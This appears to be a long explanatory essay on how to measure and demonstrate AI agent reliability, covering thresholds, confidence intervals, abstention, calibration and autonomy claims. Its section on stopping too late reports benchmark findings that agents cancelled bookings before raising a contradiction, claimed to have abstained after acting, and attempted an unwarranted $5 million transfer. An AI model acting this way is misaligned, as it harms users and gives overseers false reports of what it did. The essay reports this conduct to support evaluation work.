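The agent is worth using if either reviewer checks its work, but not if it works alone or is checked by a copy of itself. The reviewer's catch rate is the weakest assumption, because HSE's figures describe operators who respond to something like an alarm, while this reviewer sees 19 correct payments for every wrong one and may stop paying attention. The company loses money if she catches fewer than about 85% of the errors.

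The same arrangement would be unacceptable if a wrong action could injure someone. At 12,000 invoices a year, the agent makes 600 errors, so the reviewer faces more than one a day. That is far too often for low-demand mode, so the hourly limits apply. Even the best reviewer lets six errors through each year, which is about 70 times the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour. To meet that limit, she would have to miss no more than one error in about 6,800.

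### Uncertain losses and open-ended tasks

Thresholds based on consequences suit the decision users face. They allow an unreliable agent to do work where mistakes have minor consequences, and they require developers to state how serious they think a mistake would be, so that others can dispute that judgment.

The cost of a failure is often very uncertain, though. If a success is worth $10 and a failure might cost anything from $100 to $10,000, the threshold is between 90.9% and 99.9%. The company could then tolerate anywhere from about one to 91 failures per 1,000 attempts. Its estimate of the cost may also leave out losses that fall on other people. For example, a wrong diagnosis from a health chatbot may seriously harm the patient while costing the developer very little.

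The company can sometimes decide even when the range of possible thresholds is wide. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time falls short of every threshold between 90.9% and 99.9%, and one that succeeds 99.95% of the time meets them all. When a conclusion relies on a doubtful assumption, the FAA asks manufacturers to add a safety margin or show that the uncertainty doesn't change the conclusion. For an agent that succeeds 97% of the time, that would mean keeping the review until the company had a better estimate of its losses.

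A more serious objection is that AI agents have no fixed list of hazards. An aircraft has a known set of functions, and engineers have studied their failures for decades. An agent with access to a command line can do almost anything the computer's permissions allow, so nobody can list every harmful outcome, let alone give each one a probability. Narrow permissions help a good deal by removing hazards such as file deletion, but they also make the agent less useful for open-ended work.

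The FAA faced a similar problem with evacuation slides and emergency lighting. Evacuations vary so much that it couldn't define suitable scenarios for calculating the probabilities, so it exempted failures of this equipment from its general probability targets and instead requires particular design features or specific reliability tests. Companies could treat open-ended agents the same way, by requiring a spending cap, backups the agent can't reach, and human approval for anything irreversible.

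## How many trials a threshold needs

An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts has an observed success rate of 90%, but ten attempts are too few to show that its true rate is that high. An agent with a true rate of only 61% would do at least as well one time in 20. The demonstrated rate, meaning the highest rate the results support at a chosen level of confidence, is therefore about 61% at 95% confidence. The results support a claim that a system meets a threshold only if the demonstrated rate is at or above that threshold.

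### Successes in a row

The arithmetic is simplest when the system never fails. If its true success rate is R, its chance of n independent successes in a row is Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least R, a tester makes n large enough that a system below R would get through at most 5% of the time. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. The last column of the table applies the same 5% limit to a test that allows one failure.

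| Threshold | Attempts needed, no failures | Attempts needed, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

For high thresholds, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the allowed failure rate. At $5 an attempt, demonstrating a 99.9% success rate costs about $15,000. At $300 an attempt, the budget in FrontierMath Erdős, demonstrating even a 99% success rate costs about $90,000.

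Although these tests rarely pass a system whose true success rate is below the threshold, they often fail one whose rate is above it. A system with a true success rate of 90% has a 23% chance of 14 successes in a row, so it would usually fail the 14-attempt test for 80%. A system needs a true rate of about 98.8% to have an even chance of passing the 59-attempt test for 95%.

### Intervals for small samples

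When a system has several failures, the tester can calculate a confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. For three successes in ten attempts, the exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. A system with six successes in ten has an interval of about 26% to 88%, so the two systems could easily have the same true rate even though one succeeded twice as often.

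The confidence interval around a success rate narrows slowly as the number of attempts grows. An observed rate of 80% has an interval of 44% to 97% after ten attempts, 71% to 87% after 100 and 77% to 82% after 1,000.

Many testers calculate a 95% confidence interval with a shortcut based on the normal distribution, taking the observed success rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of attempts. For ten successes in ten attempts this is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty that the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the shortcut for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds some other standard methods much more reliable.

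### More attempts or more tasks

A tester could demonstrate a 99% success rate on one task by running it 299 times. To make a claim about a type of work, she needs many different tasks, because repeated attempts at one task don't measure performance on the others.

Suppose a system makes ten attempts at each of 20 tasks, always solves 12 of them and never solves the other eight. Its observed rate is 60%. Treating the 200 attempts as independent gives an interval of 53% to 67%, which is far too narrow, because the last nine attempts at each task added no information. The tester should average the attempts within each task and then calculate

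standard error = s / √M

where M is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the task averages. In the example this gives an interval of about 38% to 82%. The exact interval for 12 successes in 20 is almost the same, at 36% to 81%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how much repeated attempts help when results are less extreme. The variance of the overall score has two parts, one from the choice of tasks and one from chance within each task. With K attempts at each of M tasks,

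variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within tasks / K) / M

Repeating each task reduces the variance that comes from chance in individual attempts, but not the variance that comes from which tasks were sampled. In Miller's example, where tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, repeats can cut the total variance by at most two thirds. With 600 attempts, trying each of 100 tasks six times would give a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, while trying each of 600 tasks once would give 2.0.

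Tasks can also come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question in several languages, and the tester should then treat each group as the unit. Miller found that doing so made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, a set of maths questions in several languages. The ServiceNow benchmark has 33 types of office task in ten versions each, so M should be 33 if the claim is about new types of task. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for this kind of calculation.

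### Variation between runs

Even with a fixed set of tasks, scores change from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured this by running three open models on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, with two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each of the 12 combinations had ten runs. Within each combination, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

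At that median, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point improvement needs about nine runs of each system. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs of each, and a 5-point improvement takes two. A single run of each is too few to support the small gains reported in many papers.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model give the same output every time, didn't remove the variation between runs. In one case, two runs of the same model matched for 93 tokens before one planned to "search" for a piece of code and the other to "check" it. Only the second run repaired the fault. The setting also changed the success rate being measured. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero with the same harness.

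Scores on a single task can vary far more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

Repeating a benchmark doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% on a 500-task benchmark with one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. If we treat the tasks as a sample of similar programming work, the score from a single run has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Averaging unlimited runs would reduce that only to about 1.9.

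### A Bayesian alternative

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a description of which success rates seemed plausible before the test, and update it with the results. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose this as a replacement for pass@k when ranking models. If every success rate seems equally likely beforehand, the estimate for a task after c successes in N attempts is

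(c + 1) / (N + 2)

Three successes in ten trials give an estimated success rate of 33%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 61%. Ten successes in ten give an estimate of 92%, so the method doesn't claim that the system is certain to succeed. It can also handle partial credit, or use results from an older version of a model as the prior.

Hariri and colleagues tested the method on four maths contests by counting the attempts per question needed to settle the ranking of 11 models. On one contest, their method needed about 44 on average and pass@k about 70. But the comparison put pass@k at a disadvantage, because the reference ranking was their own measure after 80 attempts and pass@k measures something else. With a uniform prior, their method ranks models exactly as the plain average does, so its main benefit over pass@1 is the interval it provides.

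For the system that always solves 12 of 20 tasks, that interval runs from about 55% to 62%, and more attempts would keep narrowing it. It is the right interval for a claim about those 20 tasks, but much too narrow for a claim about similar tasks.

Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap, which is a cautious rule. If two models' scores differ by 5 points and each has a standard deviation of 2, their 95% intervals overlap, yet the formula in the same paper gives 96% confidence that the higher-scoring model is better. When both systems have attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends comparing them task by task. This usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference, because tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for the other.

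### What a 99% time horizon would need

As the table shows, demonstrating a 99% success rate takes 299 straight successes. This helps explain why the METR researcher would want about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths for a 99% time horizon. If each range covered one doubling, going from one minute to about 17 hours would take ten ranges and about 3,000 tasks, compared with 170 in METR's original study.

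The tasks should be varied because a narrow set might leave out the kind of task the system fails at in real use. The share of broken or wrongly marked tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 1% of tasks rejected correct work, a perfect system would have only a 5% chance of completing 299 tasks without a recorded failure. At 0.1%, the chance would be 74%.

### Failures too rare to test for

At higher levels of reliability, testing alone becomes hopeless. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, failures come at a constant average rate, and nobody has any other reason to trust it. The chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

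t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. On one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Because a repair can also introduce a new fault, a developer who updates an AI model can't simply add the old version's successes to the new one's.

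*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving. Estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

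Waymo, the robotaxi company, has since come close to the smaller figure. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, which was still too few to analyze fatal crashes separately. At the latest pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

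Injury crashes are common enough to measure. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. That is a difference of 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about 185. The estimate depends on how the company estimated the human rate, but the insurers' research institute IIHS found a reduction of 81% over an earlier 50 million miles.

### Evidence besides testing

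Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify more confidence than testing alone. One source is a development method with a good record. If ten similar products have all met their targets, the Bayesian formula gives the next one only an 11 in 12 chance of doing the same. The argument also requires the new product to resemble the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software. Mathematical proofs can rule out particular faults, but they apply to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. Combining these sources with test results helps, though usually by much less than ultra-high reliability requires.

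Their most practical suggestion is to give the safety-critical work to a separate, much simpler system, so that the complex software doesn't need to be so reliable. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment once in 100 jobs, and a simple program fails to block one such payment in 10,000. Together they let a forbidden payment through once in a million jobs. Demonstrating the program's failure rate takes about 30,000 forbidden payments without a miss, which is feasible with an automated test. The test payments have to resemble the ones the agent would attempt in use.

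In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to the problem and found that their basic conclusion still held. They said they had not set a fixed numerical limit, because the feasible amount of testing varies between systems. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but this made doubts about the test software and the marking more important. If a marking script misses half of an agent's failures, 299 consecutive recorded successes demonstrate only a 98% success rate.

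Experience after release can add evidence that laboratory tests can't, if someone collects it properly. The head of the IIHS has warned that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

### Pass, fail or undecided

The system passes if the whole interval for its success rate lies above the threshold and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the result is undecided. The table applies this rule to an 80% threshold, with one attempt at each task.

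| Successes | Exact 95% interval | Verdict at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Fail |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Undecided |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% | Undecided |
| 17 of 17 | 80.5% to 100% | Pass |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 79% | Fail |
| 85 of 100 | 76% to 91% | Undecided |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% | Pass |

Passing here requires 17 straight successes instead of 14, because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A tester who prefers to require 14 can use a two-sided 90% interval.

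The verdict also depends on which tasks the claim covers. The system that always solves 12 of 20 tasks fails an 80% threshold on those 20. For the wider set they came from, the result is undecided, because the interval for the success rate on that set extends just past 80%.

Undecided results will be common when a system's true success rate is close to the threshold. With an 80% threshold, a tester needs about 110 tasks for an 80% chance of a pass if the true rate is 90%, and about 470 if it is 85%.

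An evaluator should fix the number of tasks before starting, or at least the interval width at which she will stop. Suppose she plans 14 attempts with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and continues to 22 because a test of that length allows one. A system with a true success rate of exactly 80% then has about a 7% chance of passing, instead of the 5% she intended. Starting again with new tasks after every disappointing result is worse. If each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a system, the chance of at least one wrong pass in five tests is about 12%.

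## Letting the system abstain

An agent that misses a threshold on a whole set of tasks may still meet it on the tasks it chooses to attempt. Suppose an agent would solve 80 out of 100 tasks if it attempted them all. Instead, it attempts the 70 it is most confident about, solves 69 of them and hands the other 30 to a person. Its success rate on attempted tasks is 98.6%, and its coverage, the share of tasks it attempts, is 70%.

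The 30 tasks it hands over include 19 that it would have failed and 11 that it would have solved. If it had picked the 70 tasks it attempted at random, it would have solved 56 of them on average, which is still 80%. So abstaining raises the success rate only if the agent can predict better than chance which tasks it will fail.

Abstaining also leaves the tester with fewer results. A system with 69 successes in 70 attempts has demonstrated a success rate of only about 93% at 95% confidence. Demonstrating 99% requires 299 straight successes, and if the system attempts 70% of tasks, the tester would need about 430 tasks to get them.

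### Chow's rule and the risk–coverage curve

The idea comes from early work on machines that read text. Chow (1957) designed a character-recognition system by giving separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. A later version, now known as Chow's rule, dates from 1970. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarises it: abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of rejecting. If a mistake costs L, a rejection costs H and a correct answer costs nothing, the system should answer when

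p > 1 − H / L

where p is its chance of being right on that particular case. The formula for dropping a human review has the same form, but there p was the agent's average success rate. Chow's rule works case by case, so an agent can pay a routine invoice and hand over an odd one.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, which they called the risk–coverage trade-off. When all errors count equally, risk is the share of accepted cases that the system gets wrong:

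coverage = accepted tasks / all tasks

risk = failures on accepted tasks / accepted tasks

A risk–coverage curve shows how risk changes as the system accepts more tasks, starting with those it is most confident about. The table gives the success rate (1 minus the risk) at four points on such a curve for the agent above, assuming it solves all of the 40 tasks it is most confident about and 77 of the top 85.

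| Tasks accepted | This agent | Random choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 70 | 98.6% | 80% | 100% |
| 85 | 90.6% | 80% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Of these four options, the agent can accept 85 tasks at a 90% threshold, 70 at 95% and 40 at 99%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* treats finding the highest coverage that keeps risk within a target as a separate problem from Chow's. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv describe a method in which the user sets the acceptable risk and the system rejects enough cases to meet that target with high probability.

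### Calibration and discrimination

Chow's rule needs a good estimate of p for each case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when these estimates contain errors.

Calibration means stated confidence matches actual success, so an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Discrimination means the agent is more confident on the tasks it solves than on the ones it fails. An agent that assigns 80% to every task and solves 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which tasks to hand over. If another agent assigns 60% to every task it solves and 55% to every task it fails, it is badly calibrated, but a cut-off at 57% would separate its successes from its failures perfectly.

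*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures both. For calibration, it groups tasks by stated confidence and subtracts the average gap between confidence and success from 1. For discrimination, it uses a statistic called AUROC:

AUROC = share of success–failure pairs in which the success had higher confidence

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, but not on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Some of the newest models did worse on GAIA than their predecessors. The τ-bench AUROCs are rough estimates because they come from only 26 tasks, and an agent that solves 80% of those fails only about five.

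Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the same team's results for 15 agents. Calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, but AUROC ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. The most accurate agent succeeded 80.0% of the time, like the agent in the example, and had an AUROC of 0.54.

These scores are too low for the kind of result in the example. To solve 69 of its 70 accepted tasks and 11 of the other 30, an agent needs an AUROC of at least 0.82, because it must give the success higher confidence than the failure in at least 1,311 of the 1,600 success–failure pairs (69 accepted successes times 19 rejected failures). A lower AUROC would achieve less. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for successes and failures, an agent that solves 80% of all tasks and accepts 70% of them would solve about 88% of its accepted tasks with an AUROC of 0.75, and about 81% with an AUROC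 of 0.54.

### Making wrong answers cost points

Most benchmarks give a system no reason to abstain. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong.

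The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The earlier break-even formula for the cost of failure, L / (L + B), then equals t, so answering pays only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a target of 50%, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. (The paper misprints the penalty at 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

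Under accuracy-only scoring, the agent in the example gets 80 points if it attempts everything and 69 if it abstains on 30 tasks. With a target of 80%, it gets 0 points if it attempts everything (80 − 20 × 4) and 65 if it abstains on the 30 tasks (69 − 4).

In the published version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when its two answers disagreed. Abstaining lowered its accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would have hurt its place on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy. But it also reduced wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, and with a penalty of 1 point per error, the model's average score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

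Stating the rule helps, but models don't follow it well. Kalai and colleagues found that four leading models abstained more as the target rose, but without the two-answer check, all four scored below zero at targets of 75% and 90%, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested eight newer models on two families of problems, with a penalty of 9. Stating the rule raised the score in 12 of the 16 cases, but six scores stayed below zero. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from −109 to 18 on one family and from −170 to −106 on the other.

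A model can also abstain often regardless of the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Larger models may respond better to the target, as those in the study by Kalai and colleagues did, but a tester should check more than one target before concluding that a system follows the rule.

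Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence, so that the user can apply any cut-off afterwards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that subtracts the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it states 70% confidence and 0.30 if it states 100%, so the reward favors stating confidence accurately.

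### Agents that stop or ask for help

An agent often can't judge a task until it has started work, because a missing file or conflicting instruction only turns up along the way. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments to test whether agents stop when they should. The agent can complete one task in each pair as requested. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

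The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but abstained correctly on only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4% of the pairs right and was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 came out after the study and may do better, although the tested models' skill at solving tasks had little relation to their skill at declining them.

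Asking for help lets an agent finish a task it would otherwise have to abandon. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five pieces of essential information from each task and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated person about them. On database queries, four models solved 86% to 91% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but 5% to 39% when they had to notice the gaps and ask. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, uncovered 61% of the missing pieces, but solving a task usually requires all of them.

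Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking questions, so in that respect these tasks are harder than ordinary work. Their main measure also penalises pointless questions, so an agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five gaps scores only about 14.5%. They found that training improved both one mid-sized model's questions and its success rate, so the weakness doesn't appear to be permanent.

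*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that an agent update its estimate of eventual success as it works and hand over to a stronger model when doing so has the higher expected value. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, and the method fails when the agent's estimates are badly calibrated.

### Minimum coverage and the cost of handing over

A system that may abstain can meet almost any success-rate threshold by refusing every hard task. The agent in the example reaches 100% by accepting only 40 tasks, and could also do so by accepting only one. The threshold therefore needs a minimum coverage, for instance 95% success on at least 70% of tasks. The tester should set both numbers in advance, and choose the confidence cut-off using different tasks from those in the test. A separate minimum for each important type of task would stop an agent from reaching 70% coverage overall while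 refusing every task of one important type.

Hand-overs should also count as costs. If a success is worth B, a failure costs L and a hand-over costs H after allowing for what the person achieves, acting is better than handing over when

p > (L − H) / (L + B)

The more a hand-over costs, the less confident the agent needs to be before it acts. The table shows the total value of 100 tasks if a success is worth $10 and a hand-over costs $2.

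| Tasks accepted | Failure costs $40 | Failure costs $990 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $280 | $280 |
| 70 | $590 | −$360 |
| 85 | $420 | −$7,180 |
| 100 | $0 | −$19,000 |

The best of these choices is to accept 70 tasks with the cheaper failures and 40 with the expensive ones. A company that faces the expensive failures and needs 70% coverage therefore shouldn't use this agent.

Handing a task to a person doesn't guarantee that it gets solved. The person receives the 30 tasks that looked hardest to the agent, and they may be hard for people too. If she solves 27 of them, she and the agent complete 96 of the 100 tasks, but if she solves 18, they complete 87.

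### Stopping too late

Abstaining does little good if the agent has already taken a harmful action. Liu and colleagues describe a task in which an agent is asked to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the original booking before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, an agent took the action and then claimed to have abstained. In one simulated task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the account held too little money.

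The models were no more careful when an action would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved such actions and 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged during the task, the agent had read about it and still went ahead.

The timing of the confidence estimate matters for the same reason. The agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* rated their confidence after they had finished. A person can still discard a draft report at that point, but a refund has already been issued. An agent that takes irreversible actions needs to estimate its confidence before each one, and a tester should count it as a failure if the agent stops only after acting.

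### When the tasks change

A guarantee about risk applies to the kind of task it was measured on. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* assumes that the examples used to build the system are independent draws from one fixed source. If a company takes on suppliers in a new country, its invoices no longer come from one fixed source.

A cut-off applied outside the model, based on the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, guarantees that the model never answers more questions when the target rises. But in a small example, Moon calibrated the estimate on one set of trivia questions and used it on another, with a target of 75%, and the cut-off did worse than telling the model it could reply "I abstain".

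The usual remedy is to keep checking a random sample of accepted tasks and recalibrate when the success rate falls. This works when errors are frequent and do modest harm, but a company with a 99.9% threshold would need about 3,000 more consecutive successes after each change to show that the system still meets it.

### When abstention is good enough

A system that can abstain may not need a near-perfect success rate if doing nothing is safe and someone is available to take over. For example, a system that processes invoices can leave a doubtful one for a person to check that afternoon. An emergency valve can't abstain safely, because failing to open when the pressure rises allows the accident it was meant to prevent. A driverless car can sometimes pull over, but stopping in the middle of a junction may be dangerous.

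If an agent solves only 80% of tasks overall, its stated confidence is probably too weak a signal for deciding when to abstain to meet a 99% threshold, even where waiting is safe. An independent check, such as comparing account numbers with a verified list, may do much better because it can catch wrong payments even when the agent's stated confidence is high.

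## What an autonomy claim needs beyond a capability claim

An agent that hands its doubtful cases to a person still needs someone to be available. An autonomy claim means that the agent can work without that person, so evidence that it is capable of the job isn't enough to support the claim.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a programming job, and each attempt is independent. It has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If a test suite can identify a working version and the budget covers five attempts, the developer can fairly claim that the system can do the job. Without the test suite or a person to check, the customer gets the first version, which is wrong 40% of the time. If the job comes up every night, the agent has only an 8% chance of succeeding five nights in a row.

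A capability claim can rest on pass@k if the developer states the verifier and the budget. An autonomy claim needs pass@1, or pass^k if the job repeats. An automatic verifier can still count as part of the system, because it works without a person.

### Interventions and limits on harm

The tester also has to count interventions, meaning the times a person corrects, redirects or rescues the agent during an attempt. Let S be the share of attempts that succeed when help is available, and i the share of those successes that involved an intervention. If help never makes things worse, then

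S × (1 − i) ≤ success rate without help ≤ S

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, with interventions in half of its successes, would succeed between 40% and 80% of the time without help. The rate would be 40% if every intervention prevented a failure, and 80% if none was needed. Only a test without help can narrow that range. The reasons for interventions matter too, since approving a purchase is different from repairing a broken program.

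An autonomy claim also needs a bound on the harm a failed attempt can do, which a success rate doesn't provide. If an agent can refund at most $50 at a time and make at most 20 refunds a day, it can't lose more than $1,000 a day in refunds, however badly it performs.

### How errors add up over a long job

Unattended work often consists of many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability r, the chance that all n steps succeed is rⁿ. An agent with a 99% success rate on each step completes 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but at 95% per step this falls to 36%. To complete all 20 steps 90% of the time, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.5% on each.

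This calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that it catches and fixes a share d of its failed steps before they do any damage. Each step then ends well with probability

r + (1 − r) × d

The table gives the chance of completing 20 steps.

| Mistakes the agent repairs | 95% success per step | 99% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
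| 80% | 82% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% |

An agent that gets 95% of steps right and fixes four in five of its mistakes ends up with as many correct steps as one that gets 99% right and fixes none. Single-step success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent works unattended, unless the tester also knows how often it fixes its mistakes.

To repair a mistake, an agent has to notice it and respond effectively. Agents seem fairly good at this when a tool reports an error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes tests in which tools, logins and connections failed at random with a 20% probability, and most models' success rates fell only slightly.

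Agents have done much worse when the mistake was one of judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which two agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents' own reviews found many of the problems the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats and carried on. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and did not fundamentally change their approaches after that. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. These are only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods.

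Unnoticed mistakes can also make later steps fail, so the steps aren't independent. Ord's finding that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on could mean that agents recover from mistakes, or that they fail the hardest tasks early, leaving the easier ones. Testers can avoid this problem by measuring success on whole jobs of the same length as those the claim covers.

### Measuring reliability apart from success

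*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures reliability with twelve metrics in four dimensions:

- Consistency (four metrics): whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order and cost a similar amount.
- Robustness (three): how much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
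- Predictability (three): calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which combines the two.
- Safety (two): how often the agent stays within its rules, and how severe its violations are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

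Rewording a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", changed many models' results. A user who is present can try other words, but nobody does that for an agent working alone.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average could hide rare disasters. The researchers instead treat safety as a separate constraint, so good scores elsewhere can't offset any decline in it.

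The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends a good deal on the choice of metrics. Leaving safety out of the overall score was sensible, but it removed an area of clear progress, since recent models broke the rules much less often. Resistance to tool failures and format changes makes up two ninths of the score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so their share of the score could hardly rise.

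The outcome-consistency metric can fall when an agent becomes more useful. If an agent goes from never solving a task to solving it 80% of the time, its consistency drops from 1 to 0.36, while its pass^5 rises from zero to 33%. The agent's route may matter to an auditor but probably not to a customer waiting for a refund, yet variation in route and costs counts for twice as much as variation in outcomes.

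The researchers call these choices subjective and invite others to change the weights. They also used only one harness per benchmark and had language models judge safety. Their results are good evidence of a lag on this index, but weaker evidence that reliability in general has stalled. For an autonomy claim, the trend matters less than how inconsistent the agents still are. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the same team's summary, reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model, and that comparison doesn't depend on the index's weights.

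### What happens inside OpenAI

Companies that build agents also use them for their own work, where tasks are messier than in a benchmark. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks, fewer than 30% of all attempts would have succeeded without intervention.

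OpenAI followed this in November with estimates of how often agents finish research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. These rates already describe unaided work, so discounting them for interventions would count the interventions twice.

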